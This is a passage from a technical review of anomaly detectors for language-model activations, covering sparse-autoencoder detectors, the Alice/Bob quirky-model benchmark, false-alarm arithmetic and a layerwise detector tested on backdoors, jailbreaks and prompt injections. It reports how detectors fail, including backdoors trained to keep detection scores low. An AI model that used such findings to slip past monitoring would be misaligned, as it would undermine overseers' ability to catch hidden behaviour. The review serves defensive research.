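| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 / 26.4% | 0.904 / 64.2% | 0.901 / 64.1% | 0.861 / 62.4% | 0.983 / 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 / 28.7% | 0.794 / 35.9% | 0.756 / 26.4% | 0.780 / 34.3% | 0.982 / 87.6% |

FreqMask-KM had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on five models, by between 0.001 and 0.057, and a lower one on Gemma. Its AUROC averaged 0.904 over the five larger models, compared with 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.903 for the Gaussian mixture. The differences were larger at a 5% false-positive rate, where FreqMask-KM caught 22 percentage points more of the unsafe replies than Mahalanobis distance on Ministral but 38 points fewer on Gemma. LearnedMask-LoRA was more consistent and caught at least as many unsafe replies as Mahalanobis distance on every model. These methods all performed far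 worse than the supervised probe.

This experiment tested the detection of unsafe content, not of unusual mechanisms behind ordinary outputs. The activations came from the end of each reply, when the unsafe text was already in the model's context, and anyone could have found that text by reading the reply. The safe examples from the jailbreak benchmark were refusals, so a detector could have done well there by distinguishing refusals from compliance. The results don't show whether an SAE would reveal the hidden rule behind 47 + 53 = 100.

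FreqMask-KM also failed against a stronger attack. Chen and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests using a jailbreak method that adapts its prompt to the target model. The attack succeeded on 49 requests with Llama 3 and 47 with Qwen2, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them. The method optimised its prompts only to overcome the model's refusals, not to evade the detector.

### How much the settings matter

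Chen and colleagues chose the number of clusters and the number of features to keep for each model by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. A developer without any would have to guess these settings, and a wrong guess can greatly lower AUROC. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM reached 0.914 with 50 clusters but only 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. On Qwen3, with 100 clusters, it scored 0.915 when it kept 200 features and 0.378, worse than chance, when it kept 50. These drops are far larger than its average lead of 0.011 over Mahalanobis distance.

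The choice of layer had a similar effect. Against jailbreaks on Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.956 at layer 25 but 0.799 at layer 24. The residual stream changes little from one layer to the next, so layer 24 probably contained much the same information. The difference could have arisen because the other settings had been chosen for layer 25 and each layer had its own newly trained SAE.

Some of the ablations, which remove or replace one part of the detector at a time, also raise doubts about local sparsity as the explanation:

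- Scoring all 16,384 features instead of the most frequent ones lowered the AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-oss and 0.090 on Gemma, even with the best number of clusters. On the other four models, it changed the AUROC by at most 0.014.
- Choosing the kept features separately for each cluster lowered the average AUROC on the larger models from 0.904 to 0.790. If the relevant features differ between neighbourhoods, one would expect this to help.
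- A detector called CVDD, which uses the distance to the nearest of several centres, improved from 0.692 to 0.806 when SAE features replaced its own learned representation. But that representation came from a small neural network trained for the purpose, so the comparison doesn't show that SAE features are better than raw activations.

Chen and colleagues argue that any successful detector must exploit local sparsity, whether by design or implicitly. Mahalanobis distance, which fits one ellipsoid to all the raw activations, did nearly as well as FreqMask-KM, so their claim holds only if Mahalanobis distance exploits local sparsity implicitly.

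They also asked whether unsafe replies activate different features or the same ones at different strengths. For each cluster, they listed the features active in more than half of the safe replies and those active in more than half of the unsafe ones. The share of listed features that were on both lists had a median of at least 0.94 on every model, so the score depended mostly on strength. However, they counted only the kept features, which are by definition common in safe replies, so the comparison might have missed rarer features that unsafe replies activated.

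### Calibration with 1% of the unsafe data

FreqMask-KM raises many false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless text. Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless example: everyday situations to complete and requests for help. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe replies, the detector flagged 12% to 92% of the new examples, depending on the model. Counting the new examples as normal reduced the AUROC to between 0.265 and 0.750, with three models below 0.5.

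To correct this, they replaced the score s(x) with

a_c s(x) + b_c,

where each cluster c has its own a_c and b_c. They fitted these numbers by logistic regression, using 1% of the unsafe examples, 1% of the new harmless ones and half of the familiar safe ones. For clusters with few labelled examples, the method keeps the numbers close to values fitted on all clusters together.

| | Before calibration | After calibration |
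|---|---|---|
| AUROC, including new harmless text | 0.265–0.750 | 0.962–0.986 |
| New harmless text flagged | 12–92% | 0.2–4.1% |
| Unsafe replies caught | 0–30% | 68–98% |

The last two rows use a threshold that flags 5% of familiar safe replies. Before calibration, the share of unsafe replies caught is lower than in the table of six models, probably because this test pools all the unsafe examples instead of weighting the three categories equally.

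For each model, the calibration used one per cent of the unsafe examples, or about 3,100 of about 314,000. With about ten labelled examples of each kind, the AUROC was between 0.730 and 0.892.

Calibration works because different kinds of text fall into different clusters. Half of the unsafe replies were in two to nine clusters, and half of the new harmless ones were in one to three other clusters. The correction can learn which clusters tend to hold unsafe replies, which makes the detector more like a classifier of known kinds of text. The labelled and test examples came from the same three unsafe categories, so the improvement is little evidence that the detector would catch new kinds of harm.

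### The dispute over SAE probes

Other researchers have compared SAE features with raw activations more directly, mostly in probing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then picked the best method for each task using validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the candidates improved results. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average test performance.

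Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes with scarce data, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test inputs that differed from the training inputs. The probes brought no average improvement in any of these settings. Contrary to this finding, Chen and colleagues cite these four settings as exceptions in which SAE probes do better.

Some earlier successes of SAE probes came from weak baselines. When all probes read only the last token, SAE probes beat the alternatives on 2.2% of tasks. Letting the SAE probes use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt raised that share to 19.6%. But when Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the raw-activation probes a good way to combine tokens, the share fell to 8.7%.

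Later work has mostly supported them:

- In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), probes on SAE features and on raw activations had the same average score, 92.21, over eight text-classification tasks. A method that solves for the best sparse description of each example, instead of using an encoder, reached 92.38.
- *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations with known features. Supervised probes detected those features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. The gap therefore can't be due only to noisy language-model datasets.
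- *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a newer design that beat older SAEs on another probing benchmark but improved only marginally on the 113 tasks.

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that other groups' positive results need not contradict the negative ones, because the studies used different features, classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens. Chen and colleagues' supervised probes illustrate how much the baseline matters. On Gemma, at a 5% false-positive rate, a linear probe caught 94.2% of unsafe replies using SAE features and 75.1% using raw activations. A small neural network on the raw activations caught 91.5%, closing most of the gap.

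Probing results don't settle whether SAE features help with anomaly detection. A probe with enough labels can find a useful direction in raw activations, so an SAE has little to add. Without labels, the features determine which differences count as large, so better features could matter more. But the evidence that SAE features are better is weak. A Gaussian mixture on raw activations matched FreqMask-KM on average, and on quirky models, the SAE scores in EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* did nearly as well as Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

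### How the dictionary can fail

A sparse autoencoder may have no feature for a new computation. Evidence of the computation would then be in the reconstruction error, where ordinary errors can hide it. Suppose the error on normal examples has a typical length of 10, with a standard deviation of 1. An extra component of length 3, at right angles to the usual error, raises the length only to √(100 + 9) ≈ 10.4, an increase of less than half a standard deviation.

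A larger dictionary may not eliminate a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separated this error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, larger dictionaries reduced the linear part, but the nonlinear part stayed about the same as long as the number of active features did.

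The training data also limits which features an SAE learns. Chen and colleagues trained their SAEs only on safe replies, so training did not push them to learn a feature for a mechanism that never occurs in those replies. For offline detection, a developer could train the SAE on the trusted examples and the unlabelled batch together. The SAE might then learn a feature for a new mechanism if enough examples in the batch share it.

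Fine-tuning creates a similar problem. EleutherAI's SAE, like its normalizing flows, was trained on the original Llama 3.1, so the dictionary may have lacked directions that fine-tuning introduced in the quirky models. Training a new SAE can be quick, as Chen and colleagues trained each of theirs in less than five minutes on one graphics processor after storing the activations. But if an SAE were trained on a fine-tuned model's trusted examples, its training data would still contain no anomalies.

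Rare harmless features cause false alarms. Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features that are each active on one harmless input in 10,000, independently of each other. A trusted set of 200 examples would miss about 980 of them, so a detector that flags any input with a feature not seen in the trusted set would flag about 9% of harmless inputs. With 10,000 trusted examples, it would still flag about 4%. The diagonal distance has the same problem. If a feature has a strength of 1 on one example in 10,000 and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation is about 0.01, so it is about 100 standard deviations above its mean whenever it is active.

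A familiar concept can activate unfamiliar features. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because the feature was not active on the French phrase. A detector fitted to English text might therefore flag an ordinary French sentence. To decide whether an alarm matters, an operator could read descriptions of the features that triggered it, but automatic descriptions can be wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

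Finally, a new mechanism may combine familiar features in a new way. Suppose two features each have a strength of 2 on half of the trusted examples and 0 on the other half, but are never active together. The trusted points are then (2, 0) and (0, 2), with a mean of (1, 1) and a variance of 1 in each dimension. A new example at (2, 2) contains only familiar features, and its diagonal distance is √2, the same as for every trusted example. Using two clusters would reveal the new example, because its distance to the nearest centre is 2, compared with 0 for the trusted examples. A full covariance matrix would also reveal it, but for 16,384 features the matrix would have about 134 million distinct entries. It is hard to say how often detectors miss such combinations in practice. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* notes that no public benchmark holds back known combinations of natural-language concepts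 for testing.

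## Which family does best when all are run on the same task?

No family clearly does best on the one benchmark that covers all five. On Llama 3.1 8B, seven online detectors had average AUROCs between 0.729 and 0.762, although they used features as different as raw activations, flow outputs, autoencoder features and attributions. Scores depended far more on the task than on the detector, and most detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic but close to chance on everything else.

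### The quirky-model benchmark

Mallen and Belrose built the original datasets, in which Bob's faulty rule depends on the subject. The later comparison used these tasks:

| Task | Question | Bob's rule | Harder when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (five tasks) | Is this result correct? | Add one to the first digit of the true result | the numbers are larger |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? | the city is smaller |
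| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | the city is smaller |
| SciQ | Is this the answer to a science question? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying text? | other language models do badly on it |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive or negative? | Does it contain a word from a list of 2,000 positive words? | other language models do badly on it |
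| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a word such as "not" or "never"? | other language models do badly on it |

The arithmetic tasks are addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring and modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Bob's rules often give the right answer. For example, Rome is in the northern hemisphere and has a positive longitude, so both characters say yes, but Bob also says yes to Sydney, which is in the southern hemisphere.

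The only names in the original prompts were Alice and Bob, so a detector could have scored perfectly by responding to the name. The AUROC of Mallen and Belrose's detector did not vary significantly across eight models, which is what we would expect if the detector relied heavily on the name.

Johnston and colleagues weakened this cue by fine-tuning the models on 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contains Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of questions, with four of the names. The test set contains the hardest quarter, with the other twelve names from each group, so every name is new to the detector, whether the example is normal or anomalous. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B's activations, the extra names improved the AUROC only on modular addition and lowered it by a large amount on many other tasks.

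Johnston and colleagues presented the comparison at an ICLR 2025 workshop. It covers Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned separately on each task. The team developed its detectors on Mistral and, according to EleutherAI's second report, held Llama out for validation, so the Llama scores are the fairer test.

### Online scores

The table gives average AUROCs for the online detectors. The columns for arithmetic and other tasks are averages of the study's scores for individual tasks, with layers combined. A dash means the study gives no score.

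| Features and scoring rule | Llama, all ten tasks | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, other tasks | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.741 | 0.993 | 0.489 | 0.816 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.762 | 0.967 | 0.556 | 0.846 |
| Density under a normalizing flow | 0.581 | 0.659 | 0.503 | – |
| Flow outputs, Mahalanobis distance | 0.737 | 0.993 | 0.480 | – |
| Autoencoder features, diagonal distance | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.460 | – |
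| Autoencoder features, number never seen before | 0.737 | 0.997 | 0.477 | – |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis distance | 0.639 | 0.821 | 0.458 | 0.827 |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 0.730 | 0.932 | 0.528 | 0.850 |
| Probe shift, Mahalanobis distance | 0.652 | – | – | 0.846 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.737 | 0.942 | 0.531 | 0.852 |
| Misconception probe | – | – | – | 0.642 |

Detection failed outside arithmetic partly because Llama never learned the quirk on three of the five tasks. For each task, EleutherAI's second report measures how much worse the model fits Bob's labels than Alice's when the prompt names an Alice-like character, and how much worse it fits Alice's labels than Bob's when the prompt names a Bob-like character. The smaller of these two differences was negative on SciQ, Hemisphere and NLI, so at least one character did not behave as intended, and there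 was little or no anomaly to detect.

Llama did learn the quirk on Population and Sentiment, but the detectors still did badly. Mahalanobis distance on activations had AUROCs of 0.491 on Population and 0.541 on Sentiment, and the local outlier factor had 0.581 and 0.488. The best score on either task, with layers combined, was 0.741 for probe shift on Sentiment. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. These results are stronger evidence for that conclusion than the overall average, though they come from only two tasks.

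Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded combinations of model and task without anomalous behaviour, but their Llama averages match the mean over all ten tasks. The local outlier factor's lead on Llama came from tasks with little or no anomalous behaviour, mostly SciQ. Without SciQ, Hemisphere and NLI, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857 and the local outlier factor 0.843.

The ranking on Mistral is just as fragile. Mahalanobis distance on activations averages 0.871 in EleutherAI's first report, the highest of any online detector there, but 0.816 in the later paper. Neither source explains the change. The detector's average over single layers on Population also changed, from 0.635 to 0.867, so the team probably reran it.

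The Mistral averages also cover different tasks, since those for attributions and probe shift include squaring and the one for the local outlier factor on activations does not. On the nine shared tasks, the average for attributions with the local outlier factor drops from 0.850 to 0.837, slightly below the 0.846 for activations.

The misconception probe was trained on general misconceptions and correct statements, not on the trusted set. It scored 0.912 on Population and 0.842 on Hemisphere, but at most 0.605 on the other tasks, including 0.408 on addition. This may be because Bob's mistakes about cities resemble common misconceptions more than wrong sums do. Another detector measured how much the model's answer changed when the prompt suggested that the answer was "no" and repeated the question. It averaged 0.506.

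### When hard questions have different answers

On SciQ, nearly all the easy statements were true and nearly all the hard ones were false. On Population, all of the easy Alice-like examples were true and none of the hard ones were, because difficulty is defined so that the largest cities are the easiest and the smallest are the hardest. Mallen and Belrose had left Population out of their anomaly-detection results because its easy questions all had the same answer.

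This imbalance can push a detector below chance. When the two characters disagree about a hard SciQ question, the correct answer is almost always "false", so Alice answers "false" and Bob answers "true". Nearly all the trusted answers are "true", so Bob's answer looks normal. The first report's results for Mistral fit this explanation. A detector that used probe-shift features from all layers together had an AUROC of 0.551 on SciQ questions where the characters agreed and 0.123 where they disagreed.

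An extreme imbalance does not always prevent detection. On Population, the local outlier factor scored 0.987 with Mistral's activations. In plots of layer 16, the first principal component separated normal examples from anomalous ones, and the second separated the easy trusted examples from the hard normal ones. EleutherAI suggests that the second component may track the logarithm of a city's population. At least in this model and layer, then, the change in difficulty and the change in mechanism lay in different directions.

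### Detecting the rule or the character

Bob's rule gives the correct answer to some questions, as it does for Rome. In these cases, as with 47 + 53 in the adding network, only the process is unusual. A detector that responds only to wrong answers would fail on them.

On average, Mahalanobis distance on activations did no worse where the characters agreed than where they disagreed. Its average AUROC was 0.828 where they agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed on Mistral, and 0.750 and 0.712 on Llama. The detectors were therefore picking up something other than the answer. That could be the faulty rule or the model's representation of which kind of character it is answering as. Changing the names doesn't rule out the second possibility, because the fine-tuned model has to recognise Bob-like names to use Bob's rule.

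Modular addition gives some reason to suspect that the detector responds to the character rather than the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues list it as a task on which Mistral failed to learn the quirk, yet the local outlier factor separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999. However, these models find modular addition difficult even without a faulty rule. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, models answering as Alice had an average AUROC of only 0.59 on the hard questions. Mistral may have computed something different for each character and got both wrong, in which case its mechanisms would differ even though its answers hardly did.

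For a simple trigger like this one, a detector that responds to the character may be good enough. But a deployed model might switch mechanisms without any such cue in the prompt, and a detector would then have to respond to the calculation itself. The benchmark cannot show whether any of the tested detectors does this.

### Offline detection with quantum entropy

The quantum-entropy score, an offline detector, did best on both models, averaging 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It looks for directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted set does. The method is adapted from one Jonathan Hayase and colleagues published in 2021 for finding poisoned training data.

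The detector first whitens the test activations with the trusted covariance matrix. If the test batch were like the trusted set, its variance would then be about 1 in every direction. A much larger variance in some direction suggests that the batch contains two groups separated along it. The score is a compromise between the full Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean and the distance along the direction of largest variance. One way to write such a compromise is

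Q(y) = w₁(u₁ᵀy)² + … + w_d(u_dᵀy)²,

where y is a whitened activation, u_i is the i-th principal component of the whitened test batch, and the weight w_i is proportional to exp(αv_i), where v_i is the batch's variance along u_i. With α = 0, all the weights are equal and Q ranks examples as Mahalanobis distance does. With a very large α, only the largest component counts.

This can recover a narrow anomaly that the full distance misses. In the earlier example, the anomaly was a shift of 3 standard deviations in one of 4,096 whitened dimensions, and the full distance had an AUROC of 0.53. If half of the batch is anomalous, the variance in that direction is 1 + 3²/4 = 3.25. A detector that found the direction exactly and scored examples by their distance along it would have an AUROC of 0.97.

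Finding the direction takes a large batch, because chance fluctuations also produce directions with high variance. According to a standard result about random matrices, the excess variance must be greater than √(d/N) to show up in the largest component, where N is the number of test examples. Here the excess is 2.25, so N must be more than about 810. If only 1% of the batch is anomalous, the excess falls to 0.01 × 0.99 × 9 ≈ 0.09, and N must be more than about 516,000.

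The benchmark suits this detector because Bob-like prompts are common in the test set and all follow the same faulty rule within each task. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that Hayase and colleagues instead assumed rare anomalies and no trusted set. The offline score of 0.936 is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would find a few unusual outputs in a large batch.

On Mistral, the gain over Mahalanobis distance came mainly from two tasks where detection from activations had worked poorly. In the first report, quantum entropy raised the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.814 on NLI and from 0.687 to 0.975 on Sentiment. On Llama, it raised the AUROC on Sentiment from 0.541 to 0.789 but reached only 0.538 on Population.

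The sources describe the offline setting differently. In the paper and the first report, the detector may use the unlabelled test examples. In the second report, it has access to easy normal and easy quirky examples. The second version would be harder in one respect, because the detector would have to generalize from easy anomalies to difficult ones.

Two other offline detectors did worse on Mistral. The first, a likelihood ratio, fits one Gaussian to the trusted set and one to the test batch, and scores each example by the ratio of its densities under the two. The researchers had fewer examples than dimensions, so they first projected the activations onto the directions in which the trusted set varied. This detector averaged 0.828. The second, a mixture of two Gaussians, repeatedly reassigns test examples and refits. It averaged 0.778.

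The refitting brought no visible benefit, but it probably did no harm either, despite the lower average. At layer 19, the two detectors' AUROCs differed by at most 0.016 on the seven tasks with scores for both. The mixture has no reported scores for multiplication or modular addition, where the likelihood ratio reached 1.000.

### How much the detectors overlap

Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance on activations correlated closely with those of the local outlier factor on activations (0.97) and the number of never-seen autoencoder features (0.99), but only at 0.60 with those of the local outlier factor on attributions. Johnston and colleagues take this to suggest that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

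The correlations support the weaker claim that these detectors do well on the same tasks and layers. Two detectors could have equal AUROCs on every task and still miss different examples. The gap between arithmetic and the other tasks also produces a high correlation almost automatically. On Llama's ten tasks, with layers combined, even the attribution detector's AUROCs correlate at 0.98 with those of Mahalanobis distance. The lower correlation of 0.60 must therefore come largely from Mistral and from differences between individual layers.

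Attributions seem to carry some evidence that activations don't. On NLI with Mistral, the local outlier factor reached 0.957 with attributions and 0.513 with activations. Johnston and colleagues found several combinations of model, task and layer where activations did no better than chance and attributions did modestly better, while the reverse was much rarer. But on Sentiment with Mistral, attributions scored 0.432 and activations 0.658. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, a short summary of the first report, states that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

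The obvious next step is to combine the two kinds of evidence. EleutherAI tried this in two ways on Mistral, using Mahalanobis distance:

| Detector | Average | Hemisphere | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.988 | 0.568 |
| Attributions | 0.805 | 0.666 | 0.908 |
| Both joined into one vector | 0.850 | 0.997 | 0.468 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.909 |

Joining the features gave results close to those for activations, as we would expect if the activations diluted the attributions, since each layer contributes 4,096 activation dimensions and only 32 attributions. Averaging the scores gave results closer to those for attributions on most tasks, possibly because the attribution scores varied over a wider range and so dominated the average.

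Neither experiment gave the two detectors comparable influence. An operator could balance them by converting each score to its rank among held-out trusted examples before combining them. The possible gain is limited, because even picking the better detector for every task, which would require labelled anomalies, would raise the average only from 0.871 to 0.909.

### The distance between class centres

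EleutherAI found a better predictor of success than the choice of detector. It measured how far apart the normal and anomalous activations were at each layer:

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²/Tr(Σ).

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like test prompts, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance, the sum of every dimension's variance over both groups together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. SciQ was one exception, perhaps because its answers are imbalanced. Llama had less separation than Mistral, which accounts for much of its lower performance.

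The dilution calculation gives roughly the same thresholds. Suppose that all 4,096 dimensions have a variance of 1, that half of the test examples are anomalous, and that the anomaly shifts one dimension by δ standard deviations. Then S = δ²/(4,096 + δ²/4), and Mahalanobis distance should perform as follows:

| Shift δ | Separation S | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.53 |
| 6.4 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
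| 20.5 | 0.1 | over 0.99 |

The close match may be partly luck, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A shift along a direction with little variance hardly changes S but can greatly increase the Mahalanobis distance. This might explain why some layers of Mistral had high AUROCs on Population, addition and subtraction despite low separation.

An operator cannot use S to check a detector in advance, because computing μ_B requires labelled anomalies. EleutherAI looked for a substitute in the model's outputs but found only weak relationships with S. The variance of the output logits, which can be computed without labels, explained 21% of the variation in S.

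It is also unclear why Llama showed less separation. It was less confident than Mistral on the tasks outside arithmetic, and it leaned more towards the correct answers when answering as a Bob-like character. Across Llama's tasks, detection tended to be better where the quirk was stronger, but this relationship was weaker on Mistral. Anomalies may be harder to detect in more capable models. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues point out that earlier work on harmful requests found detection easier in larger models.

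### Why the normalizing flow added nothing

Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same result on the flow's outputs as on the raw activations for each task. For example, the AUROCs were 0.553 and 0.541 on Sentiment, and 0.965 and 0.964 on modular addition.

Affine invariance could explain this if the flow acted almost like an affine map on these prompts. A flow trained on general text might be strongly nonlinear mostly in regions where the activations from short yes-or-no questions never fall.

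However, the evidence for this explanation is thin. The autoencoder features also matched the raw activations closely, and an autoencoder is far from affine. Detectors that work in quite different ways can have the same AUROCs when most tasks are either very easy or nearly impossible. It would be more informative to compare the two Mahalanobis scores example by example, or to measure how well an affine map predicts the flow's outputs, but neither source reports such a test.

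The density score did much worse, averaging 0.581, and its results on arithmetic were erratic. It reached 1.000 on squaring and 0.882 on multiplication, but only 0.489 on addition and 0.426 on subtraction.

The sources disagree about how this score was computed. Johnston and colleagues say they computed the probability density of the activations under the flow, which would include the volume term. EleutherAI's second report says the team scored the transformed activations with the density of the prior, the simple distribution that the flow maps to. The prior here is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Scoring with the prior density alone leaves out the volume term, so the score depends only on how far the transformed coordinates lie from zero.

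Leaving out the volume term can change which activations look improbable if the flow stretches some regions more than others. If the second report is right, the benchmark never tested the flow's density. The flows also came from the original Llama model, before it was fine-tuned on the quirky tasks. For both reasons, the figure of 0.581 is poor evidence against density models in general. The result for Mahalanobis distance on the flow's outputs is more informative, because the detector refitted the mean and covariance to trusted examples from the fine-tuned model.

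### Adversarial images and the end of the project

In EleutherAI's small test on adversarial images, Mahalanobis distance on activations worked fairly well with an ordinary image classifier but not with one trained to resist such images. Attributions did only slightly better than chance on the resistant classifier, though they did about equally well at every layer.

EleutherAI says in its short summary that adversarial images are relatively easy to detect with standard methods, but this is true only of the ordinary classifier. The test images were also designed to fool only the classifier, and EleutherAI did not check whether an attacker could fool the classifier and the detector at once.

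After the disappointing results on Llama, EleutherAI lowered the priority of its work on mechanistic anomaly detection. It said it might return if it found a compelling and significantly new approach. Keenan and colleagues have since tried a new approach that does not use activations, but they tested it on only one of the quirky tasks, and without the step from easy to hard questions.

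## How many false alarms would these detectors raise in use?

Anomalous examples were common in the quirky-model test sets, but a deployed model might behave anomalously in one run out of ten thousand, or far fewer. At that rate, even a detector with an AUROC near 1 can raise a hundred false alarms for every true one. False alarms can also become more common over time, as people use the model in new ways and its normal activity drifts away from the trusted set.

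### When anomalies are rare

Suppose a model completes 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are anomalous, and a detector catches 80% of the anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false alarms from the 999,900 normal runs, so only 0.8% of its alarms are true. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, finding one anomaly takes about ten and a half hours on average.

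In general, the share of alarms that are true is

πr/(πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of runs that are anomalous, r is the share of anomalies caught and f is the false-positive rate. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only 80 false ones. That requires a false-positive rate of 80/999,900, or about 0.008%, which is one normal run in 12,500. If only ten of the million runs were anomalous, the rate would have to be ten times lower again.

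AUROC barely registers this difference. If normal and anomalous scores are both Gaussian with the same spread, the detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.987. Raising its threshold gives:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 53 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.02% | 35 | 200 | 15% |
| 0.0016% | 16 | 16 | 50% |

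A detector would need an AUROC of about 0.9995 to catch 80 anomalies with only 80 false alarms. Real detectors can do worse at strict thresholds than the Gaussian calculation predicts, as the *AgentDecept* probe did.

### Harmful requests as outliers

An early test on language models shows that a detector with a respectable AUROC can still be far from usable as an alarm. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested whether a detector could recognise harmful requests without having seen any. They fitted a mean and covariance to a model's activations on ordinary requests for help, then scored new requests by how far their activations were from that data.

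Their score was the squared Mahalanobis distance minus its diagonal version, which leaves the part due to correlations between dimensions. In the first worked example, the score is −1.6 for A = (3, 3) and 6.4 for B = (2, −2). It beat the ordinary distance at every layer of every model they tested, but a similar score did worse than the ordinary distance on quirky models.

Larger models gave better detection. The best AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the activations, using ten harmful requests as labelled examples. This raised the AUROC to 0.94 with the largest model. With a 13-million-parameter model it reached 0.86, about the same as the model 4,000 times larger had achieved without the labelled examples.

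If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.85 would catch about 20% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the million-run example, one alarm in 500 would be true. A detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch about 45% at the same false-positive rate.

Bai and colleagues point out that their distance measures how far a request is from helpful ones, not how close it is to harmful ones, so it might catch kinds of bad request that nobody has collected. It could also suit a coding assistant that should ignore every other subject. But in a general assistant, an unusual but harmless request would raise a false alarm.

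### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

A recent detector, Min and colleagues' Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, catches far more of its targets but has a much higher false-positive rate. It scores the change in the last token's hidden state at each layer and combines the layer scores into one distance, D. Using the change isolates what each layer adds to the residual stream, so content from earlier layers isn't counted again at every later layer.

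Before combining the scores, the method subtracts the mean of each layer's trusted scores and divides by their standard deviation. This puts the layers on one scale so that shrinkage doesn't favour those with large scores. D measures deviations in both directions, so an unusually small change at a layer can also raise it. The detector runs before the model writes anything. If D exceeds the 90th percentile of the leave-one-out scores of 200 trusted examples, a safe fallback message replaces the model's reply.

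The backdoor tests covered four models, two planted behaviours (negative replies and refusals) and seven kinds of trigger, including single words, sentence structures and writing styles. The averages over the 14 backdoors in each model were:

| Model | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8% | 15.6% |
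| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 12.4% |

Min and colleagues report lower main figures for the last two models, 1.3% and 4.2%, because they leave out one backdoor in each. With each of those backdoors, about 77% of attacks got past the detector. They excluded them because the models also showed the planted behaviour on clean prompts, which the method assumes does not happen. But an operator given such a model may not know this, and would then collect a trusted set that already contains the anomaly.

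They also tested the method on jailbreaks and prompt injections, using models without backdoors. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model has been asked to process, such as an email.

| Input | Share flagged, by model | Normal prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak telling the model to act as an unrestricted AI | 92–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreak with an optimised gibberish suffix | 65.5–99% | 13–22% |
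| Milder role-play jailbreak | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| Harmful request with no jailbreak | 27–92% | 13–22% |
| Injected text | 100% | 13–19% |
| Malicious code injected into an email | 100% | 13–19% |
| Malicious code injected into a coding question | 43–100% | 13–19% |

Some of these detections may reflect unfamiliar text more than unusual processing. The trusted examples for the jailbreak tests were ordinary instructions, and the detector flagged up to 92% of harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Injected code was always detected in emails, where code is out of place, but not always in coding questions. Testing the detectors on harmless role-play and on harmless text with gibberish suffixes would help distinguish the two explanations.

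Jailbreaks caused the largest deviations in early layers, injections in middle layers, and backdoors mostly in the later half of the network. A version that used only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2% of backdoor attacks on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.9% for the full method. Combining layers also made evasion harder. Min and colleagues trained three backdoors in Llama 3 to keep D low. Under the strongest training pressure they tried, the detector missed 76.5% of attacks for one backdoor, but only 16.5% and 4% for the others.

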